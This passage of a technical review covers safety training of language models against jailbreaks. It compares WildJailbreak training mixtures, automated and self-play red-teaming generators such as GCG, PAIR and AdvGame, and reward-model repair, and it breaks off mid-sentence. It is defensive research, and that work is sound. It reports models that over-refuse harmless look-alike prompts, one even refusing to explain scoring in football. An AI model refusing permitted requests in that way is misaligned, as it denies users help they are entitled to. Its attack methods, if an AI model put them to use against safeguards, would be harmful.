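The team took 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and sampled 64 rollouts on each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three safety classifiers voted on every rollout. Each prompt's difficulty score was the share of its rollouts that a majority of the classifiers judged harmful, which also estimates the elicitation probability. The team excluded 2,607 prompts on which the model never gave a harmful response, because there was no failure to correct, and five on which it always did, because there was no safe response to imitate. The other 2,388 formed the eligible pool. For each, the team randomly picked one of the model's own safe rollouts as the answer to imitate.

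They built five training sets:

- Hard: the eligible pool, sorted from the highest harmful rate to the lowest.
- Random: the same pool in random order.
- Control: an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts, each with one of the model's own responses.
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard set, alternating with benign look-alikes. These are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, here because they use the role-play and hypothetical framing typical of jailbreaks.
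- Random-Mixed: the Random set, alternating with the same look-alikes.

The team reported results from the halfway point of each run, when Hard had covered the hardest half of the pool and Random a random half. A prompt needed about six harmful rollouts out of 64 to be in the hardest half. A class B prompt from the running example, with a 1% failure rate, would reach that number about once in 20,000 sets of 64 rollouts, so the prompts in the hardest half fail much more often than class B prompts.

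The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of WildJailbreak's adversarial test prompts that got a harmful response. The two figures for look-alikes come from WildJailbreak and a second collection, WildGuardMix. The team repeated the procedure on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had 2,488 eligible prompts.

| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain harmless prompts refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain harmless prompts refused |
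|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3%, 21.8% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4%, 28.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6%, 28.1% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0%, 94.1% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4%, 92.3% | 43.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2%, 72.5% | 19.0% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4%, 54.5% | 13.7% |

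Training on hard prompts alone cut the 8B model's attack success from 11.5% to 2.1%, but the model then refused more than 80% of look-alikes. Training on the Control set raised those refusals by only 8 to 10 points, so most of the increase came from the harmful prompts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Training the 3B model on the Control set also lowered its attack success, from 20.1% to 11.8%, so the hard prompts may not account for all of that model's drop to 1.1%.

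Refusals of plain harmless prompts would matter most in deployment. If jailbreaks made up 0.1% of traffic and all other requests resembled the plain test prompts, training the 8B model on the Hard set would prevent about 9 harmful answers and add about 27,500 refusals per 100,000 requests. A real recipe would include ordinary prompts to prevent these refusals, but the example shows that judging a training set by attack success alone can be very misleading.

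### The hardest half or a random half

Training on the hardest prompts instead of random ones made little difference unless the team also mixed in look-alikes. When they did, the hardest half gave lower attack success than random prompts on both models (5.1% against 7.9%, and 3.4% against 6.8%), but the models also refused more look-alikes.

Whether the hardest half is the better choice depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and on how often users send jailbreaks and look-alikes. On the 8B model, training on the hardest half prevented 2.8 harmful answers per 100 jailbreaks and added 19 refusals per 100 WildJailbreak look-alikes. If users sent equal numbers of each, the hardest half would be better only if a harmful answer were at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal. On the 3B model, the threshold would be about four. If look-alikes were ten times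 as common as jailbreaks, both thresholds would be ten times as high. The difficulty score doesn't measure how often users send a prompt, so sorting by it can't show which choice is better.

The team suggests that the random half, which included easier prompts, taught the model to make finer distinctions. Alternatively, hard prompts may push the model further towards refusal because their safe answers were less probable to begin with. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the paper reports only one random seed.

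The tests also used only one answer per prompt, built by choosing the most probable next token at each step. Angell and colleagues' 10,000-sample experiment showed how many harmful responses such a test can miss. The results therefore establish that common failures became less common, but they provide little evidence about failures that occur at a rate of one in 100,000.

### Contrasting pairs in WildJailbreak

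The look-alikes came from the same collection as the jailbreaks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, was an early attempt to balance a large safety dataset by form as well as content. The researchers extracted about 105,000 examples of jailbreak tactics from real chatbot logs, grouped them into 5,700 clusters, and used a language model to apply random combinations of these tactics to plain harmful requests.

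WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers, uses the same tactics to disguise harmful and harmless requests, so the disguise alone does not reveal whether a request is harmful. About 79,000 of the prompts are disguised harmless requests. The dataset also includes plain requests of both kinds, and many of the harmless ones contain alarming words or touch on sensitive topics. This follows XSTest, a hand-written test of over-refusal. Larger tests of the same kind came later, including OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts according to *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026).

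To find out which kinds of prompt mattered, the developers also used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak.

| Safety examples added | Attack success, adversarial prompts | Adversarial look-alikes refused | Plain look-alikes refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Plain harmful | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
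| Adversarial harmful | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Plain and adversarial harmful | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial harmful and look-alikes | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Training on adversarial harmful prompts almost eliminated successful attacks of the same kind, but without harmless look-alikes in the training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that used a similar disguise. Adding look-alikes almost eliminated those refusals and raised attack success by only about 1.5 percentage points. On a separate set of jailbreak templates written by people, attack success fell from 36.7% with harmful examples only to 14.0% with all four kinds of examples. The developers did not explain this improvement.

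### Base rate or surface form

A model trained mostly on harmful prompts might learn that harmful requests are common and become more likely to refuse any request. If so, adding harmless prompts of any kind should reduce over-refusal, roughly in proportion to their number. Alternatively, the model might learn to refuse prompts with certain surface features, such as role-play or alarming words. In that case, refusals should concentrate on prompts with those features, and ordinary harmless prompts should help much less than harmless prompts that also have them.

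The WildJailbreak results favor the surface-form explanation. Adding adversarial harmful prompts raised refusals of harmless adversarial look-alikes by 54 points, while refusals of XSTest's plain look-alikes fell slightly. A general increase in the expected rate of harm should have raised both. The Michigan experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, because its mixed sets halved the share of harmful prompts and introduced look-alikes at the same time. No set combined jailbreaks with ordinary harmless prompts.

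*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 harmless look-alikes of harmful training prompts with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. GPT-4o wrote the look-alikes by removing the harmful part of each prompt and keeping everything else. For example, a request for help with a theft might become one about lawful access to the same object. The paper repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning on a Llama 3 model whose safeguards had been removed.

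| Test | Before safety training | RL with Alpaca prompts | RL with matched look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Look-alikes refused (JailbreakBench) | 10.0% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Difficult look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Attack success (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| Attack success (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

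With Alpaca prompts, the RL-trained model answered ordinary requests almost as often as before but refused nearly all the difficult harmless requests that looked harmful. A much smaller number of matched prompts reduced those refusals considerably, but attacks also succeeded more often. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted any other answer to a harmful prompt as a successful attack, so some of those successes may have been safe answers that didn't use the phrases.

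They also varied the resemblance directly in experiments with supervised fine-tuning. When they replaced the matched look-alikes with looser rewrites that could drop one detail, refusals of ordinary Koala requests rose from 21% to 55%. Refusals reached 60% when the rewrites could drop any number of details. Attack success on SorryBench fell from 8% to about 4% in both cases. The prompts were harmless in every version, so the overall base rate cannot easily explain the difference.

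Evidence from other systems supports this. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that deleting only the attack-associated words from harmless prompts sharply reduced refusals by models that screen prompts. These models were dedicated filters, not chat models, but the experiment directly tests how those words affect refusals.

The overall base rate matters when the training data contains no harmless prompts. In one of Xue and colleagues' supervised runs on harmful prompts alone, the model refused all of the matched look-alikes and 96% of the loosest rewrites. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71% of the look-alikes and 45% of the loosest rewrites, so resemblance made a clear difference. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also found a temporary general effect, with the probability of refusing a normal prompt rising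 to about 10% early and midway through safety fine-tuning. The paper attributes such side effects to refusals spreading between prompts that the model processes in a similar way.

The two explanations are compatible if one considers the base rate of harm separately for each form of prompt. In WildJailbreak's harmful-only mixtures, every prompt with a jailbreak disguise was harmful, so refusing all of them was correct on the training data. Adding harmless look-alikes changes the rate of harm among disguised prompts, whereas adding ordinary prompts changes only the overall rate.

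### Varying the mixture in reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts during reinforcement learning (RL). Their recipe, Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS), starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers on harmful prompts. They kept this stage light so that the model's responses would stay varied enough for RL to find better ones.

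The RL stage used harmful prompts from two public datasets and from attacks that another model had written against the partly trained model. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and half were OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones, which the paper calls ambiguous prompts. Harmful prompts made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the 2,000 training prompts, depending on the run. The evaluation tested each model against four kinds of attack and used XSTest to measure how often it refused harmless requests.

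As the share of harmful prompts rose, the model resisted more attacks, refused more harmless requests and reasoned more briefly. Models trained on the same mixtures by supervised fine-tuning or DPO barely changed. A ratio that works for one training method may therefore have quite different effects under another.

With half of the prompts harmful, the team compared TARS with supervised fine-tuning under two attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text that elicits a harmful answer, while PAIR has another model repeatedly rewrite the request. Among responses with correctly formatted reasoning, TARS resisted 93% of GCG attacks and 94% of PAIR attacks, compared with 83% and 73% for the supervised model. GCG broke the format in nearly a third of TARS's responses, and TARS resisted 84% of those attacks.

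As the sweep raised the harmful share from 10% to 90%, the number of look-alikes fell from 900 to 100, because they always made up half of the harmless prompts. Either change could have increased refusals. A separate comparison showed that including look-alikes reduced refusals without reducing safety when harmful prompts made up at least half of the mixture. This supports the surface-form explanation, although the team reported the result only as curves.

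After training on harmful prompts alone, the model refused even to explain how to score a goal in football. Kim and colleagues' runs used GRPO, so leaving out harmless prompts is risky with RL as well as with supervised fine-tuning. Markasserithodi and colleagues, however, describe harmless examples as unnecessary in their GRPO stage and critical in the supervised stage that followed. The reason may be that groups of equally safe responses give no signal in GRPO, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps training the model to imitate the same refusals.

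The reward also affects over-refusal when the prompts stay the same. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model to consider harmful interpretations in its reasoning and still give a safe final answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a limit, and separately rewarded safety in the answer. They combined resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests into one score, where 1 is perfect. Their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained on the same prompts with a reward only for the answer's safety, as in TARS. The combined score can hide a loss in either resistance or compliance, and each result came from averaging the weights of four training runs.

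Chen and colleagues likewise reduced refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 14.4% to 1.2% on an 8-billion-parameter model by adding two components to the training method. They did not report changing the prompts. A developer whose model over-refuses should therefore consider changing the training objective as well as adding harmless look-alikes.

### Whether look-alikes repair the problem or move it

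Adding look-alikes to the training data usually reduces refusals but raises attack success, which could just be a different point on the same trade-off. Without any look-alikes, a developer could send each request at random to either the original model or the one trained on the Hard set, and could reach any point on the straight line between the two models' results by changing the proportions. Look-alikes repair part of the problem only if mixed training does better than that line.

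The table applies the benchmark to the Michigan results. The last column gives the refusals of look-alikes under random routing at the same attack success rate.

| Model and test collection | Training set | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | Refused with random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, WildJailbreak | Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49% | 64% |
| 8B, WildJailbreak | Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30% | 46% |
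| 8B, WildGuardMix | Hard-Mixed | 2.9% | 51% | 26% |
| 8B, WildGuardMix | Random-Mixed | 4.4% | 40% | 20% (original model, with 3.2% attack success) |
| 3B, WildJailbreak | Hard-Mixed | 3.4% | 66% | 81% |
| 3B, WildJailbreak | Random-Mixed | 6.8% | 52% | 67% |
| 3B, WildGuardMix | Hard-Mixed | 1.8% | 73% | 74% |
| 3B, WildGuardMix | Random-Mixed | 3.8% | 55% | 52% |

On WildJailbreak, mixed training beats random routing by about 15 points on both models. On WildGuardMix, it is no better for the 3B model and clearly worse for the 8B model. After training on the Random-Mixed set, the 8B model did worse than the original on both measures. Attack success on WildGuardMix was already low, so small measurement errors could shift the benchmark considerably. Still, the improvement may not extend far beyond WildJailbreak, since all the jailbreaks and look-alikes used in training came from it. The near-complete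 repair in the original WildJailbreak experiment has the same limitation, because the same process generated its training and test look-alikes.

The RL results of Xue and colleagues are more encouraging. At 25% attack success on SorryBench, randomly routing prompts between their original model and the one trained with Alpaca prompts would refuse about 80% of OR-Bench's difficult look-alikes, while the model trained with matched look-alikes refused 57%. That model refused 18% of JailbreakBench's look-alikes, compared with about 63% under routing. The training data did not overlap with these tests, so the reduction in refusals carried over to other collections, though the model still refused some look-alikes.

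### How many look-alikes to include

The evidence supports including some look-alikes, but it does not show what share is best. Recent RL recipes vary widely. Kim and Kumar used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and only 10% of the harmless ones were look-alikes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also used equal numbers, but all of its harmless prompts were look-alikes. The safety part of Beam's mixture had five harmful prompts for every harmless one. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), a supervised study, fixed the ratio at two harmless prompts per harmful one to compare ways of choosing jailbreaks. These recipes differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the ratio by comparing their results.

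Harmless look-alikes can limit refusals even when they are a small share of the training data. In the full WildJailbreak mixture, adversarial look-alikes were 10% of all examples, equal in number to the adversarial harmful prompts, and the model refused only 1.6% of the test look-alikes. It is therefore sensible to start by matching each form of attack with a similar number of harmless prompts in the same form, then adjust the numbers based on how often the model refuses look-alikes from a collection not used in training.

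Using equal numbers of attacks and harmless look-alikes probably still overstates the danger, because half of the role-play requests in training would be harmful, while in ordinary use most people who ask for role-play presumably want a story. The mismatch matters mainly when the text doesn't show the sender's intent, as in the account-recovery example. In those cases, a developer who wants the training data to reflect real use would need far more look-alikes than attacks, and would have to accept that more attacks will succeed.

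## Generating new adversarial prompts

Training on a fixed collection of prompts can't directly correct a failure that none of them elicits, however carefully a developer sorts them. The collection also becomes less useful as training removes the failures it elicits. Many developers therefore generate new prompts. A person or a language model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The scores then guide the writer towards prompts similar to those that elicited failures.

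Generating new adversarial prompts can produce many harmful responses. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a prompt generator against a small model while also training that model to refuse. The median share of attacks that succeeded rose from about 4% in the first few updates to 40% in the last few. By comparison, ordinary traffic in the running example yields one harmful response per 91,000 rollouts.

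### The generator as a proposal distribution

A generator is a proposal distribution over prompts, learned from samples much as in the cross-entropy method. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the distribution that such training aims for. If the reward is the elicitation probability $p(x)$ and a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ holds the generator near a reference model, the optimum has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. The best generator draws prompts in proportion to

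$$\rho(x)\,e^{p(x)/\beta},$$

where $\rho(x)$ is how often the reference model would write prompt $x$. The best prompt proposal for estimating the harm rate was $d(x)\sqrt{p(x)}$.

The exponential adds little weight to prompts that rarely fail. Relative to their shares of traffic, the best prompt proposal draws class B prompts 100 times as often as class A prompts. With $\beta=0.1$, the generator's formula favors class B by only about 10%, but it favors a prompt that fails half the time by a factor of about 150. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.002 would favor class B a hundredfold, but it would also favor the prompt that fails half the time by a factor of $10^{100}$, and the generator would write almost nothing else.

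The formula also uses $\rho(x)$ where the best proposal uses $d(x)$. The reference model keeps prompts readable, but a readable prompt may still be one that nobody would send. To compute the importance weight $d(x)/q(x)$, a developer would need to know how often users send a prompt that may not appear in any log. A model's token probabilities give $q(x)$ if the developer uses its prompts unfiltered, but for prompts written by people, both $d(x)$ and $q(x)$ are unknown. A language model trained on user logs could roughly estimate $d(x)$, but multiplying probability ratios over a whole prompt would probably produce extreme weights. Developers generally train on generated prompts without weights, so each failure counts according to how often the generator produces it.

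Gaps in coverage are harder to notice when a language model generates the prompts than when they come from a fixed collection. The model assigns almost every text a nonzero probability, which satisfies the formal condition for an unbiased estimate, but a prompt with probability $10^{-50}$ will never appear in a real run.

The generator also has to adapt as the policy changes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares how vulnerable different models are to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts. Changing the safety data used in supervised fine-tuning altered the pattern of vulnerability across prompts more than repeating the training run with the same data did. The test covered three base models and only one alternative dataset, but it suggests that prompts chosen for one version of a policy may suit the next poorly.

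### Why a generator collapses onto a few failures

Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. A generator rewarded only for success gets the most reward by always using the first. A KL penalty often weakens this preference only slightly. With a coefficient of 0.005, the value Tava used, the formula above favors the first attack by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. The target model then gets almost no training against the second attack, even if users are more likely to send it.

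Tava measured the effect by comparing the generator's attacks on the same harmful request. A sentence encoder turned each attack into a vector, and the spread was the average distance between vectors. In three runs, the spread fell to between 61% and 63% of the untrained generator's after 24 updates, though in two of them it rose first. Over the same period, the attacks became more successful against the original target model.

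Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, found a more extreme case. After they trained an attacker against a fixed target, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. Its rewrites also became much less faithful to the original requests, so some of its apparent successes may have come from changing the request.

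Several remedies add a reward for diversity, but it is difficult to decide what to measure. Yun and colleagues found that rewarding distance between prompt embeddings could produce prompts that scored as diverse but mostly belonged to a few categories of harm. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded the attacker for choosing tokens less predictably. The average distance between attacks rose from 0.30 to 0.34, while their success rate fell from 84% to 73%. Inspection showed that the attacks differed mainly in surface details and still relied on a narrow set of strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, but did not test this.

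Another approach keeps an archive of distinct prompts. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes Rainbow Teaming, which arranges prompts in a grid of fixed styles and topics, and Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory to discourage repetition. The grid prevents one successful combination of style and topic from crowding out the others, but it may miss failures that span several categories or that its designers didn't anticipate.

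Distribution matching trains the generator to produce prompts in proportion to a target distribution, instead of maximizing a reward. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are a common way to do this. In Yun and colleagues' version, the target distribution is also the theoretical optimum of KL-penalized reward maximization. The practical advantage of matching is that it can keep learning from stored prompts, including kinds that the generator has stopped writing. Even so, Yun and colleagues found that the generator stayed near the failures that were easiest to find. *Stable-GFlowNet* reports that a common form of GFlowNet training is unstable and can collapse, because it has to estimate the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

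Yun and colleagues' own remedy is to periodically fine-tune the target model to refuse the attacks found so far, then restart the generator from its original weights. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the generator has to find others. The final training set combines the prompts from every round. To compare this method with an ordinary GFlowNet, they trained a defended model on each method's prompts, then attacked it with the other method's prompts. The new method's prompts succeeded 31% of the time, and the ordinary GFlowNet's succeeded 0.07% of the time. The extra fine-tuning added about 6% to training time.

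This is good evidence of wider coverage, but weaker evidence that the model is better. Scores on six general benchmarks stayed about the same, but none of them tests over-refusal. The method trains the model to refuse every prompt it collects, and some of the published examples are plain ethical questions that a model could answer safely.

### An early test with human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested whether training on attacks makes failures harder to find. A language model continued a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier failed when it accepted such a continuation. The team trained only the classifier, using labelled examples rather than reinforcement learning.

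The adversarial training data came from three rounds of attacks. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, and GPT-3 produced another 12,514 by paraphrasing handwritten examples. Contractors then wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Paraphrasing produced the most examples, but human labellers judged only 21% of them injurious, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted ones. The adversarial examples replaced randomly chosen ordinary ones, so the training set stayed at 166,210 examples, about 11% of which were adversarial by the end.

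Contractors then took about twice as long to find a failure. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures also seemed less serious to a researcher who did not know which classifier each one came from. However, researchers on the team could still find more blatant failures than the contractors did, so the contractors' times measure resistance to one particular group of attackers.

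To test performance on ordinary inputs, the team collected 100,033 new examples without selecting for injury, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three adversarially trained versions missed three, two and two. The team reasonably concluded that adversarial training had not hurt performance on ordinary inputs, but the test was too small to detect a moderate improvement. With two observed misses, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. Measuring the miss rate to within 10% would have required about 100 misses, or roughly five million labelled examples.

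A strict threshold also contributed a lot to the low miss rate. The classifiers rejected anything they scored above about 0.2% likely to be injurious, including about a quarter of harmless examples. This is tolerable in story continuation, where the system can generate another sentence, but an assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be far less useful.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

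Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker, but did not succeed. More recent systems have succeeded, and they update the attacker and the defender in the same run so that the attacks adapt as the defender changes.

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get a harmful answer and harmless requests to get a refusal, so it produces harmless prompts that look harmful as well as attacks. It rewrites only half of the requests, and the defender gets the other half unchanged, which keeps plain requests in the training distribution.

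*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvGame, which trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. If the attacker's reward were simply the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one.

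The table shows results before and after training for these two systems and for Bullwinkel and colleagues' AdvGRPO, which trains separate models with GRPO. DAN is a set of jailbreaks collected from real users. Both columns of harmless prompts contain requests that look harmful. The teams used different judges and settings, so the starting figures differ even for the same model.

| System and defender | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest |
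|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% | 99% → 98% | 95% → 96% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 70% → 9% | 36% → 10% | 100% → 94% | 82% → 81% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 59% → 6% | 49% → 42% | 99% → 70% | 84% → 88% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 86% → 21% | 39% → 24% | 99% → 89% | 96% → 94% |

All three systems made attacks less successful, and most general capability scores changed little. However, AdvGame's Llama defender refused harmless prompts from WildJailbreak more often, by 29 percentage points, while answering slightly more of those from XSTest. Testing over-refusal only on XSTest would have missed a serious problem. The same defender improved much less on DAN than on WildJailbreak, which supplied the plain requests used as training seeds.

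It is less clear how much of the gain comes from an attacker that adapts. When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to produce the right format, attack success on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the full method. On HarmBench the rates were closer, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Other choices mattered more. On WildJailbreak, scoring responses individually instead of in pairs raised attack success to 30.8%, and generating training responses with the latest weights instead of a moving average of recent ones raised it to 49.5%.

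Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on fixed prompts, using a 14-billion-parameter model and the same supplementary fine-tuning for both. Self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 37%, compared with 51% for fixed prompts. The gap was smaller on HarmBench's adversarial prompts (6.4% versus 8.4%), and the two methods were nearly equal on DAN.

Retraining the defender doesn't reliably keep the attacks varied. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, but Tava's attacks narrowed even though the defender was updated 12 times in each run. The systems use different algorithms, rewards and models, so comparing them doesn't show why the results differed. Tava's attacker had no reward for getting harmless requests refused, which may have left it with fewer ways to succeed.

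An attacker can also be too weak for the defender to learn much from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models started untrained, the defender soon dominated and its rewards varied too little for it to learn much. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was 22% when they trained the attacker alone first and 32% when they didn't, though results without this step varied widely between runs.

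### When the reward model has the same blind spot

Finding a harmful response helps only if the reward model scores it below a safe one. If the harmful response scores higher, the policy gradient makes it more probable, and oversampling the prompt strengthens this effect. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues look for such errors in the reward model and correct them before training the policy.

Their generator builds each prompt from a taxonomy of topics, goals and other components, and also writes one harmful and one safe answer to it. A separate judge assesses the policy's own answer, while the reward model scores the answers. This reveals three kinds of failure:

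- The reward model favors the harmful sample answer, but the policy's own answer is safe.
- The policy's answer is harmful, and the reward model gives it a low score.
- The policy's answer is harmful, and the reward model gives it a high score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can correct the second kind but would reinforce the third. ARES therefore first fine-tunes the reward model on the failures it scored incorrectly, then uses the repaired reward model to train the policy on the prompts that produced harmful answers. Both stages include general helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent over-refusal.

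After each success, the generator increases the weights of the components it used and of their wider categories. A cap keeps any one component from dominating. With this adaptive sampling, the repaired policy answered 95% of HarmBench prompts safely, compared with 88% when the generator chose components uniformly.

The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered 75% of HarmBench prompts safely before the repair. After the repair, it refused 10% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 7%, and it refused 19% when the team left out the over-refusal examples. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady or improved.

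When Liang and colleagues trained the policy with the original reward model, it answered 86% of HarmBench prompts safely, compared with 95% after the full repair. This suggests that repairing the reward model helped, but the run with the original model used 3,000 generated prompts and the full repair used 4,000, so some of the difference may come from the additional data.

A second search of the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. Both rates were measured on prompts drawn from the generator. The taxonomy covers only single text requests, so the search could not find failures in long conversations or tool use. It also misses any harm that the judge fails to detect.

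### Does robustness to the worst prompts protect ordinary ones?

In one sense it must. The deployment harm rate is an average of elicitation probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

$$H\le\max_x p(x).$$

If no prompt elicits harm more than once in 100,000 rollouts, the harm rate is at most one in 100,000, whatever users send. The developer doesn't need to know $d(x)$, which is the main attraction of training against the worst case.

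Liu and colleagues prove a related theorem about self-play. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, then the defender is safe on every prompt, as judged by the reward model. Harmful responses score −1, and refusals and other safe responses score at least zero. If the defender answered some prompt harmfully, the attacker could always send that prompt and hold the defender's score to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium.

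The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. For a model that samples its responses, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt can't be negative. If safe answers score 1, a prompt that the attacker never sends could still get harmful responses up to half the time. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a property of an equilibrium, not a guarantee that training will reach one.

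In practice, a developer doesn't know the maximum in the inequality, only the highest elicitation probability the generator has found. This may be far below the true maximum if the generator has collapsed. The attack success rates in these experiments are also averages over test prompts, so individual prompts can be much worse. Even a true maximum of 5% would guarantee only a harm rate of at most 5%, and the rates of interest are thousands of times lower. Showing with 95% confidence that a single prompt's elicitation probability is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 rollouts without a harmful response.

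A weaker claim is that training on adversarial prompts also reduces failures on ordinary ones, because the model generalizes. Ziegler and colleagues' test was too small to show whether this happens, and none of the studies of newer systems measured harmful responses to a sample of ordinary traffic. The closest evidence comes from undisguised harmful requests. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 14-billion-parameter models, such requests from HarmBench succeeded 5.6% of the time before training, 1.1% after training on fixed prompts and 1.0% after self-play, so the adaptive attacker added almost nothing to the clear benefit of safety training.

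In the running example, fixing class B completely would still leave class A's failures. If the risk of failure is spread evenly over class A's prompts, a generator rewarded for eliciting harmful behavior has almost nothing to learn from.

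## Training against rare bad responses to ordinary prompts

If every class A prompt has the same one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, choosing different class A prompts won't make harmful responses more common in training. 48,000 rollouts on class A would produce about 0.05 harmful responses on average. Training on class B might still help if the corrections generalized, but it would not correct class A's failures directly. The developer can instead keep the class A prompts and search for harmful responses to them.

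Zhao and colleagues train against rare bad responses with RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences). A second language model learns to write the policy's rare bad responses, and training then makes the policy less likely to produce them. Angell and colleagues similarly sampled rare responses from the unsafe copies they built, but only to measure them.

### How RePULSe works

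For each prompt, RePULSe defines a target distribution that favors low-reward responses:

$$\tau(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y)}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $c$ sets how strongly the target favors low rewards. Suppose safe answers to a class A prompt score 1 and harmful ones 0. Then 0.015% of responses sampled from the target are harmful when $c=5$, and about 55% are when $c=14$. The factor $\pi_\theta$ gives more weight to failures that the policy is more likely to produce. It also makes the target change during training, so when the policy stops producing one kind of failure, the target shifts towards the others.

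Sampling from the target directly is impractical, so RePULSe trains a proposal model $g$ to approximate it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample several responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to each prompt from the proposal and score them with the reward model.
2. Give each response the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\tilde w_i}{\sum_j\tilde w_j},\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y_i)}}{g(y_i\mid x)}.$$

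3. Use the weighted responses to move the proposal closer to the target.
4. Sample a separate set of responses from the policy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. Update the policy with both sets.

Dividing by the sum in step 2 is called self-normalized importance sampling. It removes the need to know $Z(x)$ but introduces some bias when $K$ is small, and the main experiments used only four or five responses per prompt. The weights always add up to one, so the update lowers the probability of at least one sampled response even when all of them are acceptable. These changes should largely cancel over many updates, but they add noise.

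The policy's update in step 5 follows

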